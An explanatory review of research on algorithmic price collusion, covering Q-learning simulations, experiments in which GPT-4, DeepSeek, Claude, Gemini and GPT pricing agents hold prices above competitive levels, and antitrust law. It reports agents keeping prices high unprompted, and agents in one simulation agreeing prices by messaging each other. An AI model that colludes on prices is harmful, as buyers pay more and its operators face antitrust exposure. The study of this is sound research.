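# Algorithmic collusion by LLM pricing agents: the findings of Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer

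## What is algorithmic collusion, and what did experiments before language models show?

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two pricing agents built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 compete in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Changing a few phrases in the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose above that level.

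A pricing agent is a program that sets a firm's price each period without a human deciding it. Such software was common before language models. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. The paper's own experiment, which used an algorithm much simpler than a language model, framed the current debate.

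Suppose two firms sell similar products. At the competitive price, or Bertrand–Nash price, neither firm would gain by changing its own price if they competed only once. The monopoly price maximises their joint profit, so a single owner of both firms would charge it. Any price above the competitive price is called supracompetitive.

Firms that agree to charge supracompetitive prices form a cartel. Firms can also sustain such prices through tacit collusion, in which they do not communicate or agree, but each keeps its price high because it expects its rival to respond to a price cut by cutting too. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it largely does not cover tacit collusion. Tacit collusion usually relies on a reward-punishment scheme, in which each firm responds to a rival's high price with high prices and to a low price with low ones. A firm that undercuts its rival gains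 customers for a while but loses profit in the price war that follows.

Researchers disagree about what an algorithm must do for its behavior to count as collusion. Calvano and colleagues reserve the term for high prices sustained by a reward-punishment scheme. One good reason for this strictness is an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which algorithms with no memory and no concern for future profit restricted output even more than far-sighted ones did. An algorithm that cannot remember a price cut cannot punish it, so those outcomes look more like a failure to learn than like collusion. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition from Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, under which algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. The narrow definition also requires showing what keeps prices high,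 which has proved harder than showing that they are high.

### The market

The Q-learning experiments and the later ones with language models use essentially the same simulated market. Two firms sell one product each, at a cost of 1 per unit, and set their prices simultaneously, period after period. Firm i, charging price p_i, sells

q_i = 100 · exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (Σ_j exp((2 − p_j)/0.25) + 1)

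units, where the sum runs over both firms. It helps to picture 100 potential buyers who divide themselves between the first product, the second product and buying nothing. The 2 stands for the quality of each product and the 1 at the end for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 measures how different the two products are to buyers: the smaller it is, the more readily they switch to the cheaper one. Calvano and colleagues leave out the factor of 100, which makes no economic difference. Fish and colleagues added it because "80.4 units" seemed a more natural thing for a language model to read than "0.804 units".

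A firm's profit is its margin, p_i − 1, times the units it sells. Three cases matter most:

| Prices | Units sold | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms at 1.47 (competitive) | 47.1 each | 22.29 each |
| Both firms at 1.92 (monopoly) | 36.5 each | 33.75 each |
| One firm at 1.66, the other at 1.92 | 62.4 and 21.6 | 41.2 and 20.0 |

Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises each firm's profit by 51 percent. Buyers pay more, and the share of consumers who go without the product rises from about 6 percent to 27 percent.

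The last row shows why the monopoly price is hard to sustain. If the rival stays at 1.92, a firm maximizes its profit for one period by cutting its price to about 1.66, which raises its profit from 33.75 to about 41.2 and leaves the rival with about 20. If the two firms were not going to compete again, each would cut its price.

But the firms do meet again. Under the harshest punishment, called a grim trigger, both firms respond to a single price cut by charging the competitive price forever. The cut brings in about 7.4 extra once and costs 33.75 − 22.29 = 11.46 in every later period. If δ, the discount factor, is the weight a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's, the later losses are worth 11.46 · δ/(1 − δ) today. The cut is profitable only if that is less than 7.4, which means a δ below about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues give the same threshold as roughly 40 percent.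 Their baseline sets δ at 0.95, where the later losses are almost thirty times the gain. High prices can therefore be rational in this market, but this doesn't show whether a simple learning program would learn to charge them.

### How Q-learning sets a price

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method from the 1980s. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each possible price. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit that follows from charging that price in that situation. The algorithm has no model of demand or theory of its rival. In Calvano and colleagues' baseline, the situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. The baseline allows 15 prices, evenly spaced from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

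Every period runs the same way. The algorithm finds the row for last period's prices and usually picks the price with the highest value in it. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, because a price it never tries is a price it cannot evaluate. At the start every choice is random, and the share of random choices then shrinks steadily towards zero. Once both firms have set their prices, the algorithm observes its profit and revises the one cell it has just used:

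new value = (1 − learning rate) × old value + learning rate × (profit this period + δ × highest value in the next row)

The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one new observation moves the estimate. Suppose a cell holds 600, the learning rate is 0.15, the period's profit is 33.75 and the best value in the row for the new situation is 640. The observation is worth 33.75 + 0.95 × 640 = 641.75, so the cell moves from 600 to about 606. Tacit collusion is possible only because of the second term in the bracket. With that term, a price cut that earns well today but leads to a row of low values will acquire a low value after enough repetitions.

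This procedure reaches the best policy under fairly mild conditions when a single learner faces a stable environment. That guarantee doesn't hold when two learners share a market, because each keeps changing the other's environment.

### High prices and the price war

Calvano and colleagues tested a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and how quickly random choices became less frequent, running 1,000 sessions for each combination. They stopped a session when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this condition, and those at the midpoint of the grid took 850,000 periods on average.

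Their measure of the outcome is the profit gain, the share of the distance from competitive to monopoly profit that the firms capture:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means competitive profit, and a gain of 1 means full monopoly profit. Across the grid, the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent, so with the numbers above each firm earned between about 30.3 and 32.6 per period instead of the competitive 22.29. At the main setting, both algorithms settled on the same constant price in only a little over a quarter of sessions. In the rest, they settled on unequal prices or short cycles. Prices fell with more competitors, but the profit gain was still 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four, compared with 85 percent with two.

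High prices alone would not meet the authors' own standard for collusion, so they looked for the punishment. One check was to make punishment useless. Algorithms without memory earned only modest gains, and when the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, just under the threshold worked out above, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16, of which about 12 points could come from the coarse price grid. (It crept up again at still lower values, which theory does not predict and which the authors put down to a side effect on the speed of learning.)

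In the paper's best-known check, the researchers waited until the algorithms had settled, then cut one algorithm's price for a single period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. After that, they let both algorithms set prices again. The rival cut its price in the next period, a short price war followed, and both prices gradually returned to their earlier levels, in most cases within five to seven periods. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the most common level, the rival cut its price to about 1.54. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the firm that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average, and more than 95 percent of such cuts were unprofitable.

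This looks very much like a reward-punishment scheme, and a more forgiving one than the grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues also report that after a small forced cut, both prices fell further before they recovered. This supports the punishment interpretation, because a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) dispute this reading in *Artificial Collusion*. They reduced the market to two prices, competitive and monopoly, so that they could list every possible pair of strategies. They then constructed a pair that produces the full pattern (a price cut, a price war, a return to high prices, and a loss for the firm that cut) even though the strategies are neither best replies to each other nor a collusive equilibrium. The pattern therefore cannot by itself prove collusion. In their two-price simulations,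 about 57 percent of runs ended without a collusive equilibrium, yet both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, returned to the full 15-price market and trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms. High prices and the price war both reappeared, and the one-period cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But a forced price increase set off the same kind of price war in 960 pairs, and there is little reason to expect this from a rule for deterring undercutting. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same resting point, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. The researchers then froze each algorithm and computed the most profitable multi-period deviation against it, which gained 17.5 percent on average. In their account, prices stay high because neither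 algorithm ever tries this profitable deviation.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' estimate that, at their main setting, the algorithms forgo only about 0.2 percent on average by not playing the best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say they dispute only the mechanism that others have inferred from the price war, not the earlier statistics. Every replication mentioned here also found high prices. The claim that punishment sustains those prices is less well supported than it was in 2020, which matters a great deal under the narrow definition of collusion.

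### Would a firm ever use it?

Den Boer and colleagues argue that even if the punishment is real, Q-learning would be a poor way to form a cartel. Of the objections, this one bears most directly on language models.

With a discount factor δ of 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than a tenth of a percent to its total discounted profit, but the algorithms need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. During those first 165 periods, Q-learning picks nearly all its prices at random. It earns about 28 per period, which is more than the competitive profit, but only because most of the 15 allowed prices are above the competitive price. Choosing at random from a set of prices centred on the competitive price would earn about 17, less than the competitive profit.

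The figure of 165 can be disputed because it rests on a discount factor of 0.95 per period, which implies far too much impatience for a firm that changes prices every hour. Den Boer and colleagues anticipate this objection and show that a discount factor very close to 1 does not solve the problem, because the share of runs that reach a collusive equilibrium in their two-price market then falls towards zero. Faster computers also cannot remove one cause of the slowness: while a rival still prices mostly at random, it cannot reward or punish anything, so there is no collusive strategy to learn until the random choices have largely stopped.

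Another objection is that both firms run the same algorithm, start it at the same time, and use the same settings and list of prices. Den Boer and colleagues concede that modest differences in the learning settings would probably not matter. The starting values are a bigger problem, because computing them requires knowledge of demand that the firms are not supposed to have. A firm also has reason to pick a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning against Exp3, a standard rule that shifts probability towards prices that have earned well so far. They scored both on a version of the profit gain that counts discounted profit from the first period onwards. With a δ of 0.9999, a firm facing a Q-learning rival scored 0.62 with Exp3 and 0.49 with Q-learning, and the rival's score dropped to 0.26 against Exp3. With a δ of 0.95, the choice made almost no difference, so this part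 of the objection applies mainly to patient firms.

The tone of the criticism has softened. The 2022 working paper found no immediate reason for alarm, but the version of *Artificial Collusion* published online in *Management Science* in June 2026 concludes that the threat from autonomous algorithmic collusion "remains to be seen". It still argues that so much synchronisation between rivals suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement.

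Calvano and colleagues had themselves called the time scale an open issue. They suggested that firms could train their algorithms in simulation before using them, and they paired algorithms from different sessions to test how much of the training would carry over. The profit gain fell at once from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. How long that is in practice depends on the length of a period. If a period is an hour, the original 850,000 periods come to about 97 years.

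Better algorithms learn to collude faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaced the table with neural networks, so that each observation also improves the estimates for neighbouring prices. These algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, which is still about six years at one period an hour. In 36 percent of the simulations, the punishments they had learned made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Where they did not, the gain from cutting was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

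Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* and found that German petrol stations with local competitors raised their margins after adopting pricing software. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the same researchers, put the rise in those fully automated markets at almost 40 percent. The team had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations priced, and could not see which algorithms they used.

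By the early 2020s, simple algorithms had reached high prices on their own in simulations, but only after a training period that few firms could afford and with a method that a rival could exploit. A firm can start using a language model the same day, without such a training period, because its developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents reached supracompetitive prices within 300 periods.

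## Why do the agents keep prices high, and when does the pattern weaken?

In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues ran a market of two GPT-4 agents 42 times, for 300 periods each time. In every period, each agent wrote two files of notes, its plans and its insights, which it could read in the next period. The researchers searched the plans to learn why prices stayed high. They suspected that the agents feared a price war. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans include the phrase "price war" or "pricing war".

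Of the agents' 239 sentences that mention a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To measure this, the researchers used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with model sentences such as "Avoid a price war" and "Start a price war". The agents in each run had one of two sets of instructions. About 60 percent of the 221 sentences came from agents given P1, which repeats the goal of long-run profit and led to higher prices. The rest came from agents given P2, which points out that a lower price sells more. Both groups wrote almost the same amount of text overall, so P1 agents wrote about avoiding price wars more often. But even they rarely wrote about it, and what a language model writes about its plans may not be what determines its price.

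### Rewriting the notes

Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether the notes affect prices, using a method they call implantation. They went back to just before a given period in a finished run, kept the price history, replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence, and deleted its insights, the other file of notes. Then they had the agent set a price and compared it with its original price for that period.

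For the first test, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer chose three warnings about price wars from the P1 agents' own plans. They implanted each warning in both agents, in all 42 runs, at each of periods 2 to 13, for 3,024 cases in total. The warnings raised prices by 0.039 on average, roughly 4 percent of the monopoly markup of about 0.92 over cost. Four sentences about undercutting, implanted in the same way in 4,032 cases, lowered prices by 0.038, also about 4 percent of the markup.

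Each agent lost its insights when it received a new plan, so neither figure isolates the effect of the sentence. Losing the insights can't explain both results, though, because prices moved in opposite directions. The difference between the two figures, about 0.077, is probably a better measure of the wording's effect. A bigger limitation is that every case comes from the first 13 of 300 periods. The experiment shows that a written concern about price wars can raise a price, but it is weaker evidence about what keeps prices high 200 periods later.

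The warnings had a larger effect in P2 runs (0.058) than in P1 runs (0.020), while the undercutting sentences had a larger effect in P1 runs (0.050) than in P2 runs (0.025). Fish and colleagues conclude that P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when their notes did not mention them. The differences may also have arisen because P1 prices had less room to rise and more room to fall.

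The researchers also sorted all 88,419 sentences into 20 clusters by meaning. P1 agents wrote relatively more about keeping prices within a profitable range and reacting to the competitor, and P2 agents wrote more about undercutting and exploring.

### Would the rival's response deter a price cut?

An agent's worry about a price war would be justified if its rival really did punish price cuts. To measure this, Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on the two prices of the period before, using periods 101 to 300:

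price now = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price

The constant differs for each agent and run, so the estimates reflect movements around an agent's usual price.

| Instructions (both agents) | a: own last price | b: rival's last price |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| P2 | 0.280 | 0.022 |

If its rival cuts its price by 10 cents, a P1 agent lowers its own by about 1 cent in the next period, and roughly half of that reduction carries over into the period after. A P2 agent lowers its price by about a fifth of a cent, which is hard to distinguish from no response. Fish and colleagues describe these responses as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme that is steeper under P1.

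The punishment appears too weak to deter a price cut, according to a calculation from the paper's figures. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.92, and one drops to 1.66 for a single period before returning. The cut earns that firm about 7.4 in extra profit. On the P1 averages, the rival then lowers its price by about 0.027, and the reduction halves each period, adding up to about 0.052. Near the monopoly price, each cent off the rival's price costs the first firm about 0.5 in profit, so the punishment costs it roughly 2.6 in total. The response would have to be nearly three times as strong to make the cut unprofitable.

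The calculation assumes that agents' responses grow in proportion to the size of a price cut. An average like this could fail to reveal an agent that ignores small changes but reacts sharply to a big one. Calvano and colleagues dealt with this problem for Q-learning by forcing one algorithm to cut its price and watching how the other responded. Neither the regression nor the implantation experiment includes a forced cut of this kind.

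A positive b does not by itself show punishment, because normal competition would also produce one. In this market, when a rival lowers its price, a firm's most profitable price for that period falls too. The demand formula implies that a seller who cared only about the current period, and expected its rival to repeat its last price, would have a b of about 0.4, four times the P1 figure.

An agent's expectation of a price war may matter more than how its rival would actually respond. If an agent never makes a large price cut because it expects a war, it never discovers that the war would have been mild. This would fit both the implantation results and the weak measured response. It also resembles Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's account of Q-learning, in which prices stay high because neither algorithm tries the profitable deviation.

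### Whether to call it collusion

The GPT-4 agents meet the broad definition of collusion that Fish and colleagues use, since they reached supracompetitive prices without being designed to. The evidence does not establish that they used a reward-punishment scheme, which Calvano and colleagues' narrow definition requires.

The paper's wording has become more cautious. In the abstract of the first version, Fish and colleagues wrote that the agents "autonomously collude". By May 2025, they wrote that the agents "quickly and autonomously reach supracompetitive prices and profits", although they kept "collusion" in the title. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific meaning in competition law.

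The argument for the broad definition is that buyers pay the same high price whatever the reason for it. But the reason helps predict when prices will fall. If punishment keeps prices high, they should fall when sellers stop caring about the future, cannot see each other's prices, or face more rivals.

### Patience and information

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested these predictions in the same simulated market with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights. They wrote a discount factor into each agent's instructions: 0.95 for a patient agent, or 0 for a short-sighted one that should care only about the current period. They ran each set-up ten times, stopping a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. With two sellers, they found:

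| Sellers | Price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without data on its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, different model sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent against Q-learning | 1.51 to 1.58 | 2% to 8% |

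The patience results match what a theory of deterrence predicts. They are also compatible with a further test by Fish and colleagues, in which a third set of instructions, P3, told the agents to prefer earlier profit and led to about the same prices as P2. P3 still asked the agents to maximize profit over many periods. Any discount factor below 1 fits that instruction, and high prices in this market can in principle survive down to a discount factor of about 0.39. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted agents had a discount factor of 0, so no future punishment could matter to them.

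Concern about price wars may be another reason. The P3 agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely as the P2 agents' to express it. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, led the model to pay more attention to it. The two teams also used different models, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the instructions.

The experiment with unequal data is some of the better evidence that expectations about the rival matter. In a run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent without data on its rival settled at 1.60 and stayed there. The other agent first tried a higher price, got no reaction, and eventually settled at 1.55. Its stated reason was that the rival's steady price let it gain customers by undercutting slightly. The most profitable one-period reply to 1.60 is about 1.53, so this agent came close to competing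 normally once its rival had stopped responding.

Using agents modelled on those of Fish and colleagues, Bichler and colleagues also found that hiding the rival's price, or replacing the period-by-period history with a summary, roughly halved the elevation of prices. The agents discussed the rival's behavior in 96 to 99 percent of their notes when they had the full history and could see the rival's price, but in only 3 to 6 percent when they had neither. At high prices, the agents often reasoned that an immediately profitable cut might lead the rival to charge less later, and they sometimes rejected the cut for that reason. But neither Bichler and colleagues nor Fish and colleagues tested whether such cuts would have been profitable over time, and Bichler and colleagues note that prices can stay high and stable even when a one-period cut would be profitable.

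Hiding rivals' prices does not reliably stop agents from keeping prices high. In a market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues paired two differently designed agents and hid the rival's price from one of them. That agent could still learn from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and prices stayed well above the competitive level, though this was a single run.

The Q-learning result is less informative than it looks. None of these runs settled, so Keppo and colleagues reported the lower of the two final prices, which understates the average. A thousand periods is also very little time for a Q-learning algorithm to adjust to a new rival, judging by Calvano and colleagues' pairings of algorithms from different sessions.

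Keppo and colleagues repeated the main tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each set-up five times. The ranking was similar. Prices were 57 percent above the competitive level for two patient agents, 42 percent above it with unequal data, and 36 percent above it for a mixed pair. Two short-sighted agents set prices 29 percent below the competitive level.

However, these prices are hard to explain as good strategy. The patient pair charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, each firm would earn about 23.9 per period at that price, compared with 22.29 under competition. The short-sighted pair charged 1.05, which would earn each firm about 2.3, although they were supposed to maximize their immediate profit. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated the discount factor as a cue to price high or low, without working out which price would earn the most. Under an outcome-based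 definition, the patient pair would count as a strong case of collusion, even though the firms gained almost nothing from it.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level, and conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. But they measured all of these against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers enter. Recalculating the benchmarks from the demand formula changes the picture:

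| Sellers | Price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above 1.47 | Above own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Three agents charged the full monopoly price. Four agents charged about as much above their competitive price as two did, but they covered less of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices and took 542 periods to settle instead of 195. No run with five agents settled, and the 1.51 is again the lowest final price. Adding agents made high prices harder to reach and less stable, but even five agents did not bring prices down to the competitive level within 1,000 periods.

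### Markets that mix models

Competing firms may well buy their pricing software from different vendors. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied four-seller markets using the cheapest current models from four developers (Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT), with a shortened version of the P1 instructions. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each.

When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's figure was negative because its sellers priced too high, not because they competed fiercely. Their prices averaged 2.62, so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that they lost too many customers.

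Lee's results fit poorly with the idea that fear of price wars explains which markets end up with high prices. DeepSeek mentioned price wars in its notes in 53 percent of periods and Claude in only 4 percent, yet the Claude markets were far more profitable. Sellers also did little to punish undercutting once prices had settled. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut them by at least a cent, Claude sellers cut their own price in the next period 18 percent of the time, Gemini sellers 22 percent, GPT sellers 30 percent and DeepSeek sellers 31 percent. Many of these undercuts may have been too small to be worth responding to, and Lee did not force larger ones.

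For Claude and Gemini, the starting price and inertia seem to explain much of why prices stay high. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. They lowered their prices over roughly the first 30 periods and then mostly stopped changing them. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, however, prices stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half its competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

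Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Particular combinations varied much more. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, while a market with one seller of each model reached only 0.02. Of the seven mixtures Lee tested, only the one with all four models differed significantly from its single-model counterparts after correction for the number of tests, and only on one of two tests. The choice of models had a much clearer effect on whether prices settled, which they did in 102 of 120 runs without GPT and 11 of 100 runs with it.

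Sellers that charged less than their rivals gained the most from high prices. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage equal to 28 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Fish and colleagues found a similar pattern when they paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent. The P2 agent charged less and earned more. An effective punishment would have made such undercutting unprofitable, but in both experiments the lower-priced seller earned more while prices stayed above the competitive level.

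## What can antitrust law do about high prices that no one agreed on?

Existing cartel law can probably do very little about high prices that no one agreed on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US cartel statute since 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their trade associations, and "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. Both rules concern how firms arrive at a price, and neither makes a high price illegal in itself.

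Firms that merely price alike therefore do not break these rules. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel-pricing software, the Third Circuit (the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware) said that a plaintiff in the US must show a "meeting of minds" or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Parallel prices are not enough, because each firm may have reached them alone. A plaintiff without direct proof must add other evidence, such as a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, or signs that the firms exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, motive and conduct against interest often show only that the firms are watching each other. The court accepts that such firms can keep prices above the competitive level, or even raise them above it, without overt joint action.

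European law has a similar limit. The EU's Court of Justice lets each firm adapt to what its rivals do and are likely to do, as long as the firms have no contact meant to influence that conduct. One practical reason for this tolerance is that a judge can order firms to stop meeting but can hardly order a firm to set prices without considering its rivals.

### Two merchants, no agreement

Suppose two merchants sell competing products in the simulated market, each at the competitive price of 1.47. Each separately hands its pricing to an agent built on the same language model and tells it to maximize long-run profit, without knowing what the other uses. One merchant asks the model whether using it will lead to collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this question in October 2024, the answer began "No, I won't help you collude with other sellers or form a cartel." The agents then raise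 prices to 1.79, the average the researchers recorded with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2. Under the market's demand formula, the share of customers who buy neither product rises from about 6 to 18 percent.

An agreement is hard to find here. The merchants have not communicated with each other. Each has a contract with the model's developer, but it covers software, not prices. The agents see each other's prices, as any competitor can, and respond to them, which would be legal if two human managers did it. The agents' notes about avoiding price wars do not help a plaintiff much, because the rival never reads them.

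### The cases so far concern shared data

Most recent enforcement deals with a different situation, in which competitors feed confidential data into the same software. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the software vendor as the hub, the competitors as the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors as the rim. Without the rim, the vendor just has separate contracts with its customers, which courts treat much more leniently.

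The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The US Justice Department settled with the company in November 2025. Daniel Glad, who leads the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, summarized the terms in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. RealPage may use only rental data that is at least twelve months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement restricts the flow of competitors' data through pricing algorithms but doesn't ban the algorithms themselves.

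In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, hotel guests sued several Atlantic City casino-hotels and Cendyn, the company that provided their pricing software, Rainmaker. The guests alleged that each hotel continuously supplied non-public prices and occupancy figures, that the software used these data to recommend rates to all of them, and that the hotels accepted 90 percent of the recommendations. According to the complaint, the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. Casino-hotels have an unusually strong reason to fill their rooms because guests also gamble, so keeping rates up while occupancy fell appeared to be against each hotel's own interest.

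The trial judge dismissed the case because the guests who sued had not plausibly alleged an agreement among the competitors. In July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal, finding that the alleged data sharing, together with the other allegations, made an agreement plausible. The judges borrowed a test from a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that if it isn't acceptable for "a guy named Bob" to collect every competitor's confidential pricing information and tell them all what to charge, it probably isn't acceptable for an algorithm either. The guests still have to prove their allegations.

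Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents the Atlantic City ruling as a break with *Gibson v. Cendyn*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of a similar suit against Las Vegas hotels in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in April 2026. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because by the time of their appeal the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped the hub-and-spoke claim and argued instead that the hotels' separate software licences restrained trade. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* therefore counts the Atlantic City ruling as the first by an appeals court to directly address how to plead such a conspiracy.

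Neither ruling covers the two merchants. Their agents see only public prices, so "Bob" has no confidential information to collect. The merchants are more like the petrol stations in an example that a research group gave the Third Circuit to warn it against going too far. In that example, several stations use spreadsheets with the same pricing formula. The court replied that the hotels' alleged conduct went well beyond that.

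California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, comes somewhat closer. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The data need not be confidential, so the definition could arguably cover a language model that two rivals both use. But the statute prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm only as part of a conspiracy or similar arrangement, or where someone coerces another business into adopting the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The merchants might therefore be easier to sue in California, but the absence of an agreement would remain a good defence.

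Independent pricing could become harder to distinguish from an agreement if a vendor sold the same ready-made pricing agent to many rivals. Fish and colleagues point out that OpenAI's store for customized versions of ChatGPT already offers pricing assistants. A vendor who told competing sellers that prices would rise if they all adopted its assistant would be making the kind of pitch that the hotel guests say Cendyn made.

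### "The model did it"

Glad also discussed the possibility of a language model acting as the hub. He said that most AI providers train on their users' inputs by default. If competing firms enter confidential data and know that it will shape each other's recommendations, the model could connect them as RealPage's software allegedly did. Training seems to be a weak way to share current prices, since a new model usually reaches customers months after developers collect its training data. The RealPage settlement permits using year-old data.

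Glad's remarks on compliance apply more directly to the two merchants. He argued that a firm cannot claim to have a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said. That standard is hard to meet with language models, because even their developers cannot fully explain their output. But Glad also tied intent to what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, and he accepted that Section 1 requires a meeting of minds. A firm that does not understand its pricing tool may have no good answer for investigators, but that failure does not amount to an agreement.

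Glad said he was not previewing a theory for bringing charges, and courts have not yet settled the matter. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* notes that a 2015 criminal case involving pricing algorithms ended in a plea deal, and that the department considered criminal charges over rental software before choosing a civil suit.

### Agents in use, and agents that can talk

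Little is publicly known about language models that set real prices. Fish and colleagues list Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI pricing tools, along with Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Keppo and colleagues add that Delta uses its tool for part of its domestic fares, and that Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop. Generative AI includes more than language models, so the airline tools may work differently from the agents in the experiments. These examples don't show whether two language-model agents have competed in the same market and raised prices there.

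Real agents may also have more ways to coordinate than Fish and colleagues' agents, which could affect each other only through prices. In 2026 the testing company Andon Labs ran a simulation in which language models managed competing vending-machine businesses and agreed on prices by messaging each other. This would be an easier case for a court, because the messages record an exchange of assurances. It would be harder to decide whether a firm is responsible for an agreement that its agent made without any human at the firm knowing. Glad raised a version of this question, but his answer covered people who knowingly use a system to do what they could not lawfully do themselves.

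### Changing the instructions

One possible remedy is to regulate what firms tell their agents, but Fish and colleagues doubt that this would be straightforward. P1, the prompt that led to the highest prices, only repeats that the agent should pursue long-run profit. A regulator would have no reason to object to it and could hardly forbid firms to ask for profit.

A regulator could instead require firms to tell their pricing agents to avoid collusion. Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini agents this instruction without specifying how to follow it. The average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost, between two patient agents, and to about 1.05 when one agent was patient and the other short-sighted. Only the pair with unequal access to data ended near the competitive level, at 1.44. Each figure comes from five runs.

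The instruction has a strong effect, but it pushes the price well below the competitive level. At a price of 1.04, the demand formula gives each firm a profit of about 2, compared with 22.29 at the competitive price. No firm would willingly keep such an instruction. Keppo and colleagues themselves doubt that firms would have an incentive to add one, or that an agency could verify that they had.

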